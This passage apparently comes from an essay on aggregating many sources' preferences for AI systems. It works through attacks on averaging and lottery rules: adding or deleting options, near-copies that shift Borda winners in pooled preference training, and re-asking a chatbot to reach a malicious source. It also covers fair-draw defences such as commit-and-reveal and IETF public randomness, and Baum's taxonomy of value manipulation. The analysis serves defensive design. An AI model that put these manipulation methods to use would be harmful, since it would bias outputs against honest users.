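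The attack works when the gap from A down to K is more than (1 − ε)/ε times the gap from A down to B, which is nine times if ε is 0.1 and 99 times if ε is 0.01. An adversary can usually think of something worse, so one who controls the menu can get around the cap with any positive share of the weight, much as they could control an uncapped average by reporting a score of a billion.

How much harm this does depends on which scale is right. On the two-option scale, the honest sources lose everything, but on the three-option scale they lose only 0.02. If K is as bad as the three-option scale implies, the lottery does worse than averaging, because the malicious source can now name K instead of B. The lottery then picks K a tenth of the time, and the honest sources lose 0.10 on average. An adversary who can design B as well as K could place B 0.11 below A. Averaging would then pick B every time,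 and the honest sources would lose about the same amount under either rule.

The designer can defend averaging by fixing the scale before seeing the menu. For a chatbot, 0 might mean an answer as good as a refusal or worse, and 1 an answer as good as an expert's. K would then no longer narrow the gap between A's and B's scores, though a useless answer and a disastrous one would both score 0. Alternatively, the sources could veto K before rescaling. Removing only the options that every source likes less than the same alternative isn't enough, because the malicious source can claim that K is its favourite.

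The vote between two random options fails whenever both are terrible. If two of five options are terrible, that happens one time in ten. If an adversary adds five more terrible options, seven of the ten are terrible and the chance rises to 47%.

#### Near-copies and missing options

An added option can change the result without being terrible. Pooled preference training ranks answers roughly by Borda count, and adding a near-copy of one option can change the Borda winner. Suppose five people prefer P to Q and four prefer Q to P, so P wins. An adversary then adds Q′, which everybody ranks just below Q. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, P now has 10 points and Q has 13. The adversary has made Q win without casting a vote, which matters if outsiders can supply the answers that raters compare. Under random dictatorship, P would still have five chances in nine.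 If someone added a near-copy of P, the two versions would share those five chances.

Removing options can be just as effective. If the adversary deletes C from the ten-source menu, honest welfare under averaging drops from 0.80 to 0.50, because the malicious source can then tip the close contest between P and Q. The lottery's result doesn't change, since nobody names C. Deleting P would help the honest sources under the lottery, because the P-supporters would name C instead and expected honest welfare would rise from 0.50 to 0.60. To do harm under the lottery, the adversary would have to delete both P and C, which would reduce expected honest welfare to 0.45.

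### Controlling the draw

Averaging uses no randomness, except perhaps to break ties, so anyone with the reports can check the result. Checking a lottery also requires proof that the draw was fair. An administrator who can choose the random number can choose the source, and one who can secretly redraw is nearly as powerful. If a malicious source has a 10% chance in each draw, it has a 52% chance of being picked at least once in seven draws and a 90% chance in 22.

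Chatbot users may be able to influence which source is drawn without any access to the system. If every request for a new answer triggers a new draw, a user who wants the malicious source's answer can keep asking until that source is drawn. The developer could make the draw depend on the question, so that repeating the same question gives the same source, but the user could then reword it to get a new draw.

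#### Commit and reveal

People who don't trust each other can make a fair draw with a commit-and-reveal scheme. Suppose a company and two auditors want to draw one of ten sources, numbered 0 to 9.

1. Each of the three secretly picks a digit at random and attaches a long random string to it.
2. Each publishes a hash of the result. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a message, but from which nobody can feasibly recover the message or find another message with the same code.
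3. Once all three hashes are public, everyone reveals their digit and string, and the others check them against the hash.
4. They add the digits, and the last digit of the sum is the number of the source.

Nobody can change their digit after seeing the others', so the result is fair if even one participant picked at random. Without the random string, anyone could hash all ten digits and see which one matched.

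The last person to reveal can work out the result before anyone else and refuse to continue. If the others then start again, a saboteur in that position gets a second attempt, which raises a 10% chance of winning to 19%. A penalty for refusing reduces the temptation, but it has to be larger than the value of winning the draw.

#### Public randomness

The IETF instead selects its nominations committee using numbers that nobody involved can influence. In the early years, a member of the clergy, or one year the chair's spouse, picked names from a container. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes the later method. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers, then names the exact formula and future random events, such as government lotteries, that will supply the numbers. Once the winning numbers come out, anyone can run the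 formula and check the result.

In July 2026 the chair published the final list of volunteers and named four lotteries, from New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia, in the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026). The formula joined their winning numbers into one string and hashed it with a counter. The first hash, read as a number and divided by 168, the number of volunteers, left a remainder of 20, which selected the volunteer at position 21. The second hash was divided by 167 to select from the remaining volunteers, and so on.

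Several rules prevent less obvious cheating. Eastlake explains that the last event should supply a lot of the randomness, because otherwise someone with a little influence over it could calculate which outcome suited them. The list must also stay fixed after publication, since removing one name changes the divisor and can change every selection. If the formula picks someone ineligible, the administrator skips that person and takes the next one it picks. The timing of the lotteries matters for the same reason. After complaints in 2025, the chair moved all the lotteries to dates after the deadline for challenging the list, as the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) announced.

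The method did not prevent a dispute in 2006. That year's chair had published the list late and left an ineligible person on it. The formula did not select that person, but the chair announced that he would run it again with new numbers to remove any doubt (reproduced in Farber, 2006, *more on Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*). John Klensin objected that a second draw is unbiased only if the decision to hold it comes before anyone has seen the first (mailing-list thread *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here*, 2006). This objection applies even when the chair acts in good faith. In the ten-source example, an administrator who supports P and may redraw once after seeing the result raises P's chance from 50% to 75%.

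Ned Freed proposed forbidding a redraw once anyone with discretion has seen the result. Eastlake (2006), replying in the same thread, doubted that any procedure could remove discretion completely, since a company might merge just when its share price was due to be used as a random number. The IETF can at least avoid a fresh draw when someone withdraws. In *Nomcom 2015* (2015), the chair planned to rerun the formula with the same numbers and invite the eleventh person on the resulting list.

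An AI company that draws a source for every query can't wait for a national lottery each time. It could combine one public number per day with each query's serial number, but users who knew the formula could then time their questions to get the source they wanted. Adding a secret key to the formula would prevent this. The company would publish a hash of the key before the public number came out and reveal the key the next day, so that auditors could check every draw.

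### Manipulating society's values

Someone can also change what the honest sources want, or which people exist to be asked. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classifies the ways to manipulate an AI system that follows the combined values of society. Such a system needs answers to three questions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the results (aggregation). An adversary can interfere when designers build the answers into the system, or later when the system is in use. Baum gives these examples:

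| | While designing the system | While using it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | – |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change to how the system combines values, including hacking, as a change to its design.

In the most extreme example, one country spends its money on AI and builds a powerful system that follows the values of everyone alive. Another country spends its money on weapons and kills the first country's population, and the system then follows the killers' values. Neither the lottery nor averaging protects against this, because both count only the sources that remain. Similarly, Baum argues that a system that counts everyone now alive underrepresents Indigenous peoples because of the genocides committed against them.

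An adversary might also create new sources. If AI systems were counted as sources, their owner could gain votes by copying the software onto more machines. One successful attack on that software might then change the values of every copy.

Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's combined values in the actor's favour, including ethics teaching and the campaign for women's suffrage. Not all manipulation is bad, so designers need a standard for telling good from bad before they can defend against the bad kind. They can't get that standard by asking what society values, because the answer depends on whom they ask and how they combine the replies.

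Baum suggests three possible tests for a manipulation. It might be bad if an existing social choice process, such as democratic lawmaking, forbids it, if it makes standing, measurement or aggregation worse, or if it is wrong under an independent ethical theory. Killing opponents could pass the first test in a dictatorship, where no such process made the laws, and the second if only living people count. It would then fail only the third, which is one reason Baum thinks AI ethics shouldn't rely entirely on social choice.

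Designers can also manipulate the choice between the lottery and averaging. Baum warns that when several designs are ethically defensible, designers can pick the one that favours them and defend it on principle. Self-interest gives a designer in a 30% minority a reason to prefer the lottery and one in a 51% majority a reason to prefer averaging.

Once there is an ethical standard, Baum proposes governance measures ranging from public education to law enforcement and diplomacy, adjusted as AI systems change. A hybrid system could also mainly maximise people's experienced wellbeing and follow their combined values only where doing so would reduce wellbeing only slightly. This would limit what an adversary could gain by adding voters or changing their minds. But somebody would still have to decide how to measure wellbeing and whose to include, and an adversary could try to influence those decisions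 instead.
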